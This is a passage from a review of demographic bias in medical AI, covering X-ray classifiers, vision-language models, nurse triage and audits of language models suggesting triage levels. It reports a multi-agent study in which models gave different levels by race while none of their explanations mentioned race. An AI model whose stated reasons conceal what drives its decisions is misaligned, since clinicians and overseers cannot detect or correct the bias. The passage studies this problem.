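Glocker and colleagues repeated the test on networks that could not have learned this. On the Stanford data, a disease model and a network trained only on everyday photographs both identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. A disease model trained only on white patients reached 0.79, and even a network with random settings reached 0.67. The test therefore measures whether information about race remains after the network processes an image, but it can't determine whether the disease predictions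 depend on that information.

They then looked for signs that the disease predictions depended on race. Training one network to predict disease, race and sex together didn't improve its disease predictions, and race and disease mostly corresponded to separate patterns in its internal features. But some statistical tests did link race to the disease scores. For example, Black patients had lower effusion scores. The team concluded that they had no strong evidence that the models used race, but that their methods might miss weak effects.

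Gichoya's team wrote that models that can identify a patient's race from an image "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes by race. Their experiments didn't test this, and they acknowledge that their study found no new disparities. Researchers are still studying the difference between encoding a patient characteristic and using it, including in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

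### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a pattern that helps a model predict the label in its training data but has no medical connection to the disease. Earlier models, for example, learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, because some hospitals had more sick patients than others. A model can use race, sex or age in the same way.

A chest X-ray model can miss more disease in one racial group without recognising race, by relying on a shortcut. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, and the images look different from those taken in the X-ray room. Suppose staff use the portable machine for most ill white patients but send more of the ill Black patients to the X-ray room. A model that learns to associate portable images with illness will then miss more disease in Black patients. Exposure, positioning and image processing could have the same effect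 if they vary with race.

Differences in machines, hospital sites or machine settings might also help a model recognise race. Gichoya and colleagues trained models on images from a single type of equipment and a single hospital location, and the models could still recognise race. Differences between machines or sites are therefore an unlikely explanation. The result is weaker evidence against differences in settings, because staff can use the same machine differently for different patients.

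*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* sets out one way to test for a demographic shortcut, which is to compare many models that retain different amounts of information about a characteristic and see whether those that retain more have larger gaps between groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, made a similar comparison among 3,456 models trained on the Boston data. Models from which race was easier to predict tended to have larger racial gaps in missed effusions (a correlation of 0.71). The correlation between how easily age could be predicted and the age gap in false "no finding" results was 0.82.

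A correlation between models could have another cause, such as some models having trained for longer. Yang's team also tried removing demographic information from the models. In one method, a second network predicts the patient's group from the first network's internal features, and training penalises the first network when the prediction is correct. This and similar methods could nearly close the gaps at the original hospital with little loss of overall accuracy. That is better evidence than the correlation that the models were using demographic information, or something closely tied to it, but it doesn't prove that the information was medically irrelevant. The widest gaps, of up to 30 percentage points, were between old and young patients, and age affects how likely a patient is to be ill.

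### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

Yang and colleagues next tested the Boston models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. The team examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere had only a weak positive correlation.

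A gap changes when moving to a new hospital affects one group more than another. For women and men, the arithmetic is

new gap = old gap + (change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate).

One model trained at Stanford gave false "no finding" results to women and men there at nearly the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, this error rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than at Stanford, which left a gap of 3.2 points between them. Testing the model only at Stanford would not have revealed this gap.

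The formula shows where the problem arises but not why. One likely reason is that a correction depends on local patterns. Developers might balance a model's errors at a hospital that uses portable machines mostly for older patients, but the errors would no longer be balanced at a hospital that uses them for everyone in the emergency department. New patients may also differ in how ill they are, or their doctors may record diagnoses differently. The researchers found several kinds of significant differences between the datasets, so they couldn't attribute the change to any one difference.

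They also looked for a better way for developers with data from only one hospital to choose a model. Choosing the model that retained the least information about patients' groups worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. The penalty method described above gave the smallest average gaps at new sites. This fits the idea that shortcuts are unreliable outside the hospital where a model learned them. But only one of the five outside collections, Stanford's, recorded race, so the evidence on racial gaps comes from a single move between two American hospitals.

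At the original hospital, models with more equal false "no finding" rates across groups tended to have less equal calibration, as expected from the conflict between fairness standards. A hospital buying a model that its developer calls fair would therefore need to ask which standard the developer used, and then test the model on its own patients.

### Vision-language models compared with radiologists

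Newer models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without needing a list of labelled diseases. To check for pneumonia, the software compares the image with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and picks the closer match. These vision-language models are a type of foundation model, which developers can apply to many tasks. The reports still reflect radiologists' judgements, so dropping the labels may not remove this source of bias.

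In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the vision-language model CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford X-rays. CheXzero detected pleural effusion, lung opacity and an enlarged central chest about as accurately as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But its rates of missed disease differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' rates did, and the gap was especially large between Black women and white men. A second vision-language model gave similar results.

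The racial comparison is less certain than it appears from the team's extremely small P-values. About 5% of the full Stanford dataset comes from Black patients. If the test set has the same mix, it includes only about 36 X-rays from Black patients, and even fewer showing any one disease. The correct answers also came from radiologists, so if radiologists tend to miss the same findings, those misses would not count as errors for the three in the study. This could make the three look fairer than they are.

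The team also compared the model with radiologists on 5,323 X-rays from Vietnam, which didn't include data on patients' race, and again reported larger gaps between groups for the model than for the radiologists. The team had no radiologists for comparison on the larger Spanish dataset, but the model's errors varied between groups there too. The gap between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of the 48 findings examined, and the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45. For breathing tubes in the neck, the age gap was 100 points, meaning the model found every case in one age group and none in the other. A result that extreme, from 163 images in all, probably reflects very small numbers in at least one group.

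The researchers also asked three experienced chest radiologists to guess the sex, age and race of patients in 480 Boston X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. A simple predictor using CheXzero's internal features identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* had earlier reported that another foundation model's features differed more by sex and race than those of a model trained on the Stanford data. As with the older classifiers, neither result shows that the models use race to make a diagnosis.

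Vision-language models aren't consistently less fair than ordinary classifiers. Yang's team found that CheXzero, a vision-language model, had smaller gaps than a conventional model on Boston test images but generally larger ones at other hospitals. Adding the patient's group to the prompt, as in "The female patient has pneumonia", reduced the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia. The comparison with radiologists tested the model alone, so it doesn't show how fair a radiologist would be with the model's help, which is how many hospitals would use it.

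### Darker skin

A rash that looks red on pale skin may look purple or brown on dark skin, so a model that learned to diagnose skin disease mainly from photographs of pale skin could miss it. Bernhardt and colleagues cite dermatology as an early source of concern about biased training data. But the skin-image tests in Yang's 2024 study compared patients by age and sex, so the gaps in those tests don't show how well the models work on darker skin. Recorded race would be a poor substitute for skin tone, as it was in the oximeter studies. A useful test would measure skin tone directly and include enough confirmed cases of each disease at every tone to compare how many the model misses.

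## Emergency triage by nurses, with and without machine-learning support

When patients arrive at an emergency department, a nurse decides how urgent each case is, which affects how long they wait. Several large American studies have found that nurses assign Black patients less urgent levels than white patients with similar complaints. The findings on women conflict, partly because researchers have no agreed way to tell which level was correct. Some hospitals now give nurses software that estimates each patient's risk and suggests a level. One tool appears to have improved the detection of severe illness more in Black patients than in white patients, but the evidence is limited and some of the researchers had ties to the tool's maker.

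### How a nurse assigns a level

More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). A nurse applies it by working through four questions.

1. Does the patient need lifesaving treatment right now? If so, the level is 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
3. How many types of resource, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids, will the patient need? None means level 5, one means 4, and two or more mean 3.
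4. If the answer so far is level 3, are the pulse, breathing rate or oxygen reading in a dangerous range? If so, the nurse may raise the patient to level 2.

Only the last question depends mainly on measurements. The second depends on how the nurse interprets what the patient says, and the third on the nurse's guess about what a doctor will order. Suppose a woman of 50 arrives tired and with a tight chest. A nurse who suspects a heart attack puts her at level 2, while one who suspects anxiety but still expects the doctor to order an ECG and a blood test puts her at level 3.

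The scale separates the sickest patients from the least sick. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, reports that in a 2003 test of an earlier version at seven hospitals, doctors admitted 83% of patients at the most urgent level and 4% at the least urgent. The scale is much less useful at the middle levels, where most patients are placed.

### Checking levels against later treatment

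*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of triage accuracy, covers 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California from 2016 to 2020. The researchers judged each assigned triage level by what happened to the patient afterwards. They counted a level 3 patient as undertriaged if staff later gave a lifesaving treatment or certain critical drugs, and as overtriaged if the patient used fewer than two types of resource. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing these classifications agreed with 96% of them.

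By this standard, nurses gave the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%. They assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment.

The table gives the rates by race and sex, calculated from the study's counts. It also gives the relative risk of undertriage, adjusted for age, other illnesses, vital signs, neighbourhood poverty, hospital and other factors.

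| Patients | Overtriaged | Undertriaged | Adjusted risk of undertriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 26.0% | 3.1% | 1 (reference) |
| Black | 34.6% | 4.0% | 1.18 |
| Hispanic | 31.0% | 3.3% | 1.01 |
| Asian | 27.8% | 3.1% | 1.01 |
| Men | 29.7% | 3.7% | 1 (reference) |
| Women | 28.3% | 3.0% | 0.81 |

The adjusted figures compare undertriaged patients with correctly triaged ones and exclude overtriaged patients. In the same comparison without adjustment, Black patients' risk of undertriage was 1.45 times white patients', so the adjustments removed more than half of the excess. The remaining excess, 18%, corresponds to about 5,000 visits by Black patients over the five years. The consequences of undertriage probably varied a lot among those visits, since Sax and colleagues classed only a third of all undertriage as meaningful.

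Women had a 19% lower risk of undertriage than men, although researchers often report the opposite. Black men had the highest risk, 41% above that of white women.

### Comparing patients with similar complaints

Other researchers have compared the triage levels patients received, without judging whether each was right. Patel, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Patient sex, racial and ethnic disparities in emergency department triage*, examined 186,840 adult visits to three emergency departments in the southeastern United States: one academic, one urban and one rural. They adjusted for age, insurance, type of complaint, other illnesses, means of arrival, time and crowding. White women were less likely than white men to get level 1 or 2, and Hispanic and non-White women were generally the least likely. The differences did not change significantly with waiting times, so crowding doesn't seem to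 explain them. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) also found that nurses at a single American medical centre were more likely to rate men as urgent.

In *Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Severity Index Scores*, Vigil, Alcock and colleagues (2015) adjusted for heart rate, breathing rate and reported pain, as well as the nurse's age, sex and experience. They found that nurses at 22 Veterans Affairs emergency departments gave Black veterans less urgent triage levels.

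*Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) may offer the most informative comparison, because it also examined what doctors did after triage. Across 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments, Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent triage levels than white patients. Yet doctors evaluated them more intensively than white patients with the same main symptoms. If nurses had rated these patients lower because they were less ill, we would expect doctors to have done less for them. However, the study measured intensity from billing, and doctors may also do more for patients who have no regular physician or whose earlier records are missing.

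### Why bias in triage is hard to isolate

Sax's finding that nurses undertriage women less often than men and Patel's finding that they give women urgent levels less often can both be true. Women with a given type of complaint may be less ill on average than men with it, in which case the nurses are right. But Sax's standard is based on later treatment, so it misses a nurse's mistake if the doctor repeats it. Suppose a man and a woman have the same heart attack and both get level 3. If the doctor sends the man for an emergency procedure within the hour but orders the woman another blood test, the man counts as undertriaged and the woman as correctly triaged.

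The same problem affects overtriage. Chang's study of Boston and Michigan hospitals found that Black patients received several routine blood tests less often than comparable white patients. A Black patient assigned to level 3 who should have had two types of test but had only one would be counted as overtriaged.

Most other studies of accuracy have relied on experts to review patient records or hypothetical cases, but experts can share the nurses' assumptions. Adjusting for the patient's complaint has a similar weakness, because the nurse usually records it. If nurses record a woman's tight chest as "anxiety" and a man's as "chest pain", a study that compares patients with the same recorded complaint will compare her with men recorded as having anxiety and find no bias.

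A racial gap can also appear only after adjustment. In *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, a study of children's behavioural-health visits, nurses undertriaged 8.1% of Hispanic, 8.3% of Black and 8.5% of white patients. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for white children, according to BlackDoctor.pro's *Why Over- and Undertriage Disproportionately Affects Black and Hispanic Children*. This can happen if minority children more often have characteristics that make undertriage less likely, or go to hospitals where it is rarer. Which figure better measures unfair treatment depends on whether those characteristics are good reasons to assign a different triage level.

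Bias in nurses' judgement should affect triage more for complaints that rely on the patient's word, such as pain and breathlessness, than for those that staff can measure or handle by a fixed protocol, such as fever or stroke. Comparing the two groups can therefore help narrow down the cause. Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints*, at a hospital with a separate area for urgent cases. They also took the patients who were in that area when doctors decided where to send them next, and checked whether the nurse had sent them there at the start. A patient who had to be moved there from elsewhere was probably undertriaged, whatever complaint the nurse recorded.

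### What a less urgent level costs

Undertriage harms patients if it delays their care. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, measured the delay in 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies. For patients with bleeding around the brain, undertriage was associated with a 2.4-minute delay in ordering a scan, which is probably too short to matter. For those with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, it was associated with delays of 8.9 minutes in ordering a scan and 64 minutes in leaving the department for definitive care. Earlier studies estimated the death rate for some of these tears at 0.5% to 2% per hour. Vague symptoms, which can mislead doctors as well as nurses, may have caused some of the delay.

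Among patients with ST-elevation heart attacks, however, those who were undertriaged waited no longer than the others for an electrocardiogram, because nurses at these hospitals follow a protocol that usually gets one ordered within five minutes of arrival. Such a protocol can protect patients from a biased triage level, provided that their symptoms trigger it. About a fifth of the heart-attack patients did not have chest pain as a main complaint.

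### Swapping the patient's sex in nurses' records

A counterfactual audit avoids the problem of differing symptoms by comparing each patient with a copy whose recorded sex has been changed. A real nurse can't assess the same patient as both a man and a woman, so in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used a language model to imitate nurses' triage decisions.

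Researchers took 144,888 adult visits to Bordeaux University Hospital, excluding those at the most urgent level and those for conditions specific to one sex, such as pregnancy. They trained a language model on half of these records to predict the level the nurse had assigned. On the other half, the model agreed with the nurses about as well as human experts agree with each other in published studies (a weighted kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A second language model rewrote each test record with the patient's sex swapped in the notes and the sex field. The team repeated the experiment on 76,432 visits to a Boston hospital.

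| Share of pairs in which | Bordeaux | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| The two versions got different levels | 8.4% | 28.2% |
| The female version was less urgent | 4.8% | 15.2% |
| The male version was less urgent | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Difference between the last two rows | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

The second and third rows are calculated from the study's results for each direction of the swap. Most of the changes cancel out, so the flip rate is far larger than the disadvantage to women. In Bordeaux, the female version was rated about one hundredth of a level less urgent on average. The difference was largest among patients at level 3, where nurses have the most room for judgement.

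Some of the changes may come from the rewriting itself. When the team swapped the sex only in the notes, the model rated patients as more urgent on balance, by 10 to 12 percentage points, whichever way the swap went, so a preference for one sex can't explain the shift. The main estimate combines swaps in both directions, which should cancel much of this effect, but a difference of 1.1 points still calls for caution.

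Two more tests suggest that the model learned at least some of the bias from the records. In Bordeaux, the disadvantage to women appeared when the triage nurse was a woman and almost vanished when the nurse was a man, which random errors in the model wouldn't easily explain. In Boston, when the team retrained the model on records with every mention of sex removed, the difference between men's and women's average predicted levels fell from 0.033 to almost zero, and agreement with the nurses rose slightly. Deleting sex therefore reduced the bias, at least in the average level, whereas deleting race had not removed the bias from the care-management score.

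Guerra-Adames and colleagues warn that their results concern documented decisions and are not evidence of how nurses behave at the bedside. The model has no access to a patient's pallor or tone of voice, and the Boston notes are discharge notes, which doctors write after the visit. Swapping the patient's sex leaves the rest of the record unchanged, so if nurses describe women's pain as milder, both versions contain the milder description and the audit misses that bias. The team extrapolates the Bordeaux figure to about 110,000 less urgent triage levels for women in France each year, but says this number should carry little practical weight. They propose a better test, in which clinicians who don't know the patient's sex assign levels to the same notes.

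### How decision-support tools estimate urgency

Unlike the Bordeaux model, most triage software in use is meant to improve on nurses' decisions. TriageGO, a well-documented example, uses the patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and means of arrival to estimate the risk of outcomes such as intensive care, surgery or admission. It relies on decision trees, according to JikGuard's *What if AI ran ER triage?*, and is not a language model.

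A decision tree sorts past patients using a series of yes-or-no questions. For example, a tree might group patients who are over 65, have a pulse above 110 and are short of breath. If 12 of the 100 past patients who met all three criteria went to intensive care, the tree assigns the next such patient a 12% risk. Averaging the results of many different trees gives a steadier estimate. The software converts the risks into a suggested triage level, which the nurse accepts or overrides.

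Other hospital systems are working on similar models. Mount Sinai in New York trained one on more than a million visits to predict admission, then compared its predictions with those of over 500 nurses on nearly 50,000 new visits. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. Sax's own team is building models to predict critical illness and admission, according to AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*.

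### What happened when hospitals used one

Andrew Taylor of Yale and colleagues studied TriageGO at three emergency departments in the northeastern United States between 2020 and 2023, comparing care before and after its introduction. JikGuard reports that nurses using the tool became better at recognising patients who needed critical care and that patients spent less time in the department. *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, an advertisement in Becker's Hospital Review for a talk by the researchers, reports that time to initial care fell by 33%, time to care for critically ill patients fell by 17.3%, and nurses safely moved 18.7% of mid-level patients to a different level. The pandemic changed how many people came to emergency departments during these years and how ill they were, so the software may not account for all of the improvement.

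Neither account gives figures by race or sex. A companion letter by Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*, addresses equity. *Racial Disparity Report spotlights AI triage inequities*, an article from AI CERTs, which sells professional certificates, reports that sensitivity for severe cases rose by 7.7 percentage points in Black patients and 2.4 points in white patients. If so, nurses using the tool recognised about 77 more per 1,000 severely ill Black patients and 24 more per 1,000 severely ill white patients.

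That would narrow a gap that had disadvantaged Black patients, but the article doesn't include the starting rates, the change in false alarms, or separate results for women and men. A hospital can raise sensitivity by rating more people as urgent, which lengthens the wait for everyone at that level. Three of the letter's seven authors also listed an affiliation with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, the tool's maker. The result is encouraging, but an independent team needs to confirm it, preferably by introducing the software at randomly chosen hospitals.

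### Nurses' levels or later outcomes as the label

TriageGO's developers had a good reason to avoid training it on nurses' triage levels. Hinson told ED Management that an algorithm trained on decisions that favoured one racial group can be expected to make similarly biased decisions. In an invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women have stomach pain, and 100 in each group need emergency surgery. Nurses give level 2 to 90 of the men who need surgery but only 60 of the women who do. A model trained on the nurses' levels would rate women with stomach pain as less urgent. If all 200 who need surgery eventually get it, a model trained on surgery would estimate a 10% risk for both sexes, because the nurses' mistake doesn't affect the label.

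The correction fails if doctors make the same mistake, because surgery and admission depend on doctors' decisions, which can be unfair too. If doctors send 20 of the ill women home and another hospital operates on them, those women count as healthy, like the untested patients in the fever example.

Models that predict admission are especially prone to learning bias from doctors' past decisions. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 376,211 emergency visits in Boston, one with race as an input and one without. Doctors had admitted 43.4% of white patients, 28.6% of Black patients and 25.0% of Hispanic patients. Adding race barely changed accuracy (an AUROC of 0.839 against 0.838), but it raised white patients' predicted chance of admission by an average of 1.9 percentage points and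 lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. This means doctors admitted Black and Hispanic patients less often than white patients with similar recorded age, complaint and vital signs. The data can't show whether those patients were less ill in ways nobody recorded or whether doctors were less willing to admit them. If doctors were less willing, the model with race would reproduce that bias in its predictions for new patients.

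Both models also used the nurse's triage level as an input, so a tool trained on outcomes can still pick up bias from triage. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) raises this risk for tools that predict admission.

When treatment works, outcome labels can understate how urgently a patient needed care. A man with dangerously low blood sugar might be triaged to level 2, get an injection of glucose within minutes, and go home that evening. A model trained to predict admission would treat him as low-risk and might give the next such patient a lower priority. Such cases are common. In Sax's 2023 data, concentrated glucose accounted for half of the level 3 visits that counted as undertriage because of a critical drug. Counting urgent treatments as outcomes, as Sax did, would catch these cases, but it would still miss a patient with a kidney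 stone who needs fast pain relief and little else.

Missing medical history is a further problem that a better label can't solve, since patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance*, a University of Pennsylvania thesis, tested a triage model with more complete lists of patients' medical problems. The model performed better for both Black and white patients, but improved more for white patients.

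## Large language models asked to triage patients

Like TriageGO, a large language model can read a triage note and suggest an urgency level, but it learned mainly from general text rather than a hospital's own outcomes. In counterfactual audits, the models' answers often change with the patient's stated sex or race, but not always in the same direction. Some models rate women as less urgent than men with the same symptoms, while others show no clear difference between the sexes. Several rate Black patients as more urgent than white patients, the opposite of what studies of nurses found.

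### One patient in two versions

Young and Matthews built their audit, EQUITRIAGE, from the records of a Boston emergency department. One case is Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain, which she rates 8 out of 10, and rapid breathing, at 46 breaths a minute. Her pulse is 78 and her blood pressure is recorded as 211/10, though the 10 is presumably a typing error. A second version of the case is identical except that the patient is a man called DeShawn. The names are invented, and both are common among Black Americans, so the swap changes the patient's sex but not their apparent race.

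The prompt tells the model that it is an experienced triage nurse and asks for an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level with a brief reason. If Keisha gets level 3 and DeShawn gets level 2, which is more urgent, the pair counts as a flip to the woman's disadvantage.

This kind of audit doesn't require anyone to know the correct triage level, but it can't show which of the two answers was wrong. A flip can be due to chance, because a language model may answer the same text differently between runs. Researchers can measure this by running identical text twice. They can also compare the number of flips in each direction, since chance alone should produce about as many flips against men as against women.

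### Nine models and 1.7 million answers

According to Young and Matthews, an early audit by Zack and colleagues, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2024, found racial and gender bias in OpenAI's GPT-4 across four clinical uses. In a much larger study, published in Nature Medicine in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented, and repeated each case with 32 different patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair* (2025) reports that the models produced more than 1.7 million answers about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

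The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled high-income. Doctors' recommendations didn't support these differences.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, shows more clearly how small the effects on triage were. It used 500 invented cases and 432,000 answers. Across all nine models, labelling a patient Black, Native American, homeless or transgender raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly one or two extra urgent ratings per 100 cases. Only two models showed a significant difference in triage on their own.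 In one, Llama 3.1 70B, Black patients' urgency score was 2.7% higher than that of patients with no label (P = 0.035). With 23 groups and nine models, there were 207 possible triage comparisons, and about ten would usually reach P < 0.05 by chance.

The effects on mental health recommendations were much larger, and they persisted in a newer model. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks*, tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in every case that carried certain LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. GPT-5 also rated several marginalized groups as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing for them.

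Some labels can be medically relevant. A doctor might reasonably ask more about the mental health of a patient who sleeps on the street. But it is hard to think of a medical reason to recommend a mental health assessment for every gay patient, including one who comes in with a broken wrist.

### Large flip rates and smaller sex differences

EQUITRIAGE tested five models with four prompts and collected 374,275 answers. The table shows the results for the plainest prompt, based on 9,346 pairs per model. The last three columns are calculated from the study's flip rates and its ratios of flips against women to flips against men.

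| Model | Pairs with different levels | Female version less urgent | Male version less urgent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 4.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.5 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 points |

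DeepSeek and Gemini undertriaged women relative to men, while Nemotron slightly favoured women. For the other two models, the difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek's bias against women was about four times as large as the 1.1-point difference the Bordeaux audit found in a model trained to imitate nurses.

The results were most lopsided for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version less urgent in 10. The ratio was only 1.45 to 1 for psychiatric complaints, where Young and Matthews had also expected a large gap.

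Young and Matthews took any flip rate above 5% as a sign that a model was sensitive to the patient's sex. This threshold appears to have been too low for most of the models. One of their prompts left out the patient's name, age and sex, which made the two versions of each pair identical, so any flips must have been due to random variation between runs. With this prompt, Gemini flipped in 0.5% of pairs, GPT-4.1 Nano in 4.8%, DeepSeek in 11.9%, Mistral in 13.5% and Nemotron in 63.5%.

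DeepSeek therefore changed its answer about as often when the two versions were identical as when they differed by sex, so its flip rate is little evidence of bias. The direction of its flips is good evidence, because flips against women were more than twice as common as flips against men when the text included the patient's sex, and equally common when it was removed. Nemotron could easily give a nurse two different triage levels for the same patient entered twice, which makes it unsafe for patients of either sex.

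The team also changed the name and the sex separately. In DeepSeek, changing only the word "female" or "male" and the pronouns still produced 1.57 flips against women for each flip against men. Replacing the name with another of the same sex and race produced no clear preference. The Gemini results are harder to interpret because the team used a different online service for this test than for the main test. Three very different changes to the text each altered 18% to 19% of Gemini's answers, which suggests that the change of service caused many of those differences.

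### The same headache at 25, 38 and 65

In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) found a much larger sex difference using a single invented patient. The patient has had a constant headache for two weeks, with blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. Wong gave this description to three models 30 times for each combination of age and sex. The table shows how often each model recommended the emergency room instead of a doctor's appointment or self-care.

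| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

All three models rated the symptoms as serious for every patient, at about 7 to 9 out of 10. Wong attributes the gap to what he calls diagnostic substitution, in which the model chooses a diagnosis partly from the patient's age and sex and then bases the urgency on that diagnosis. For young women, the models favoured idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), a build-up of pressure in the skull with no tumour or other visible cause. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mainly affects women of childbearing age. Doctors usually treat it in outpatient clinics. For men, the models more often suggested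 a possible tumour, which calls for a prompt scan.

The models reasonably favour idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) as the likely cause. But IIH can permanently destroy a patient's sight, and nobody can rule out a tumour from a description of symptoms. Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent investigation whatever their likely cause, so the patient's sex should affect the diagnosis but not the urgency.

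Some of the results fit this explanation well. Gemini diagnosed IIH in every 38-year-old woman and in 27% of men of that age. It never diagnosed IIH in 65-year-olds of either sex, and the gap in emergency referrals disappeared at that age.

Other results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Claude mentioned IIH for every 25-year-old of either sex, yet sent nearly all the men to the emergency room and hardly any of the women. It usually also listed a possible tumour for the men, which may explain the difference. But it diagnosed IIH in 87% of 38-year-old women and still sent all of them to the emergency room. Gemini mentioned a tumour or other mass in 87% of its answers for 25-year-old women and sent none of them to the emergency room. GPT-5.4 mini diagnosed IIH in 67% of 25-year-old women and 53% of men the same age, a difference too small to account for a 60-point gap in referrals.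 A better test would give the model a fixed diagnosis and change only the patient's sex.

The study also tested only one description, and running it 30 times is not the same as testing 30 patients. The small P-values therefore show that the models responded consistently to this text, not that they would respond the same way to other complaints. Without doctors' answers for comparison, Wong couldn't determine whether the models sent too few women or too many men. Many of the answers recommending a doctor's appointment for women also called for a prompt or urgent assessment, so having only three options may have exaggerated the difference.

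EQUITRIAGE found roughly the opposite age pattern. Gemini 3 Flash showed no bias against women aged 18 to 44, but among patients over 65 it had 2.13 flips against women for each flip against men. The two studies used different models, and EQUITRIAGE covered every kind of complaint. A model's bias could well vary by complaint, since each has its own sex-linked diagnoses. If so, an audit of headaches in young women would be a poor guide to how the same model handles chest pain in older women.

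### More urgent levels for Black patients

Developers are starting to combine several copies of a language model into a team, hoping the copies will correct each other's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether this also removes racial bias. They used 120 real emergency cases from Boston and changed only the patient's race, so "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" in one version and a white male in another.

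Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first answered separately, then read some or all of each other's answers over two rounds, and a final step combined the results into one decision. The researchers tried five models (Qwen3, Mistral Small 3.1, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3) and four arrangements that determined which copies could read which answers.

Even before the copies read each other's answers, the models more often gave the Black version the more urgent level. Llama, for example, did so in 99 comparisons and gave the white version the more urgent level in 11. This preference remained in the final decisions for all 20 combinations of model and arrangement. On average, Black patients' levels were 0.02 to 0.07 of an ESI level more urgent than white patients'. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to a net increase of one level for about one patient in 20. Hispanic and Asian patients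 also got more urgent levels than white patients in nearly every combination.

In a separate run, the researchers asked each copy of two models to explain its answers. The final triage level chosen by the team of copies differed between the Black and white versions of a patient in 62 of 720 comparisons, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. A doctor who read only one patient's explanation could not detect the bias.

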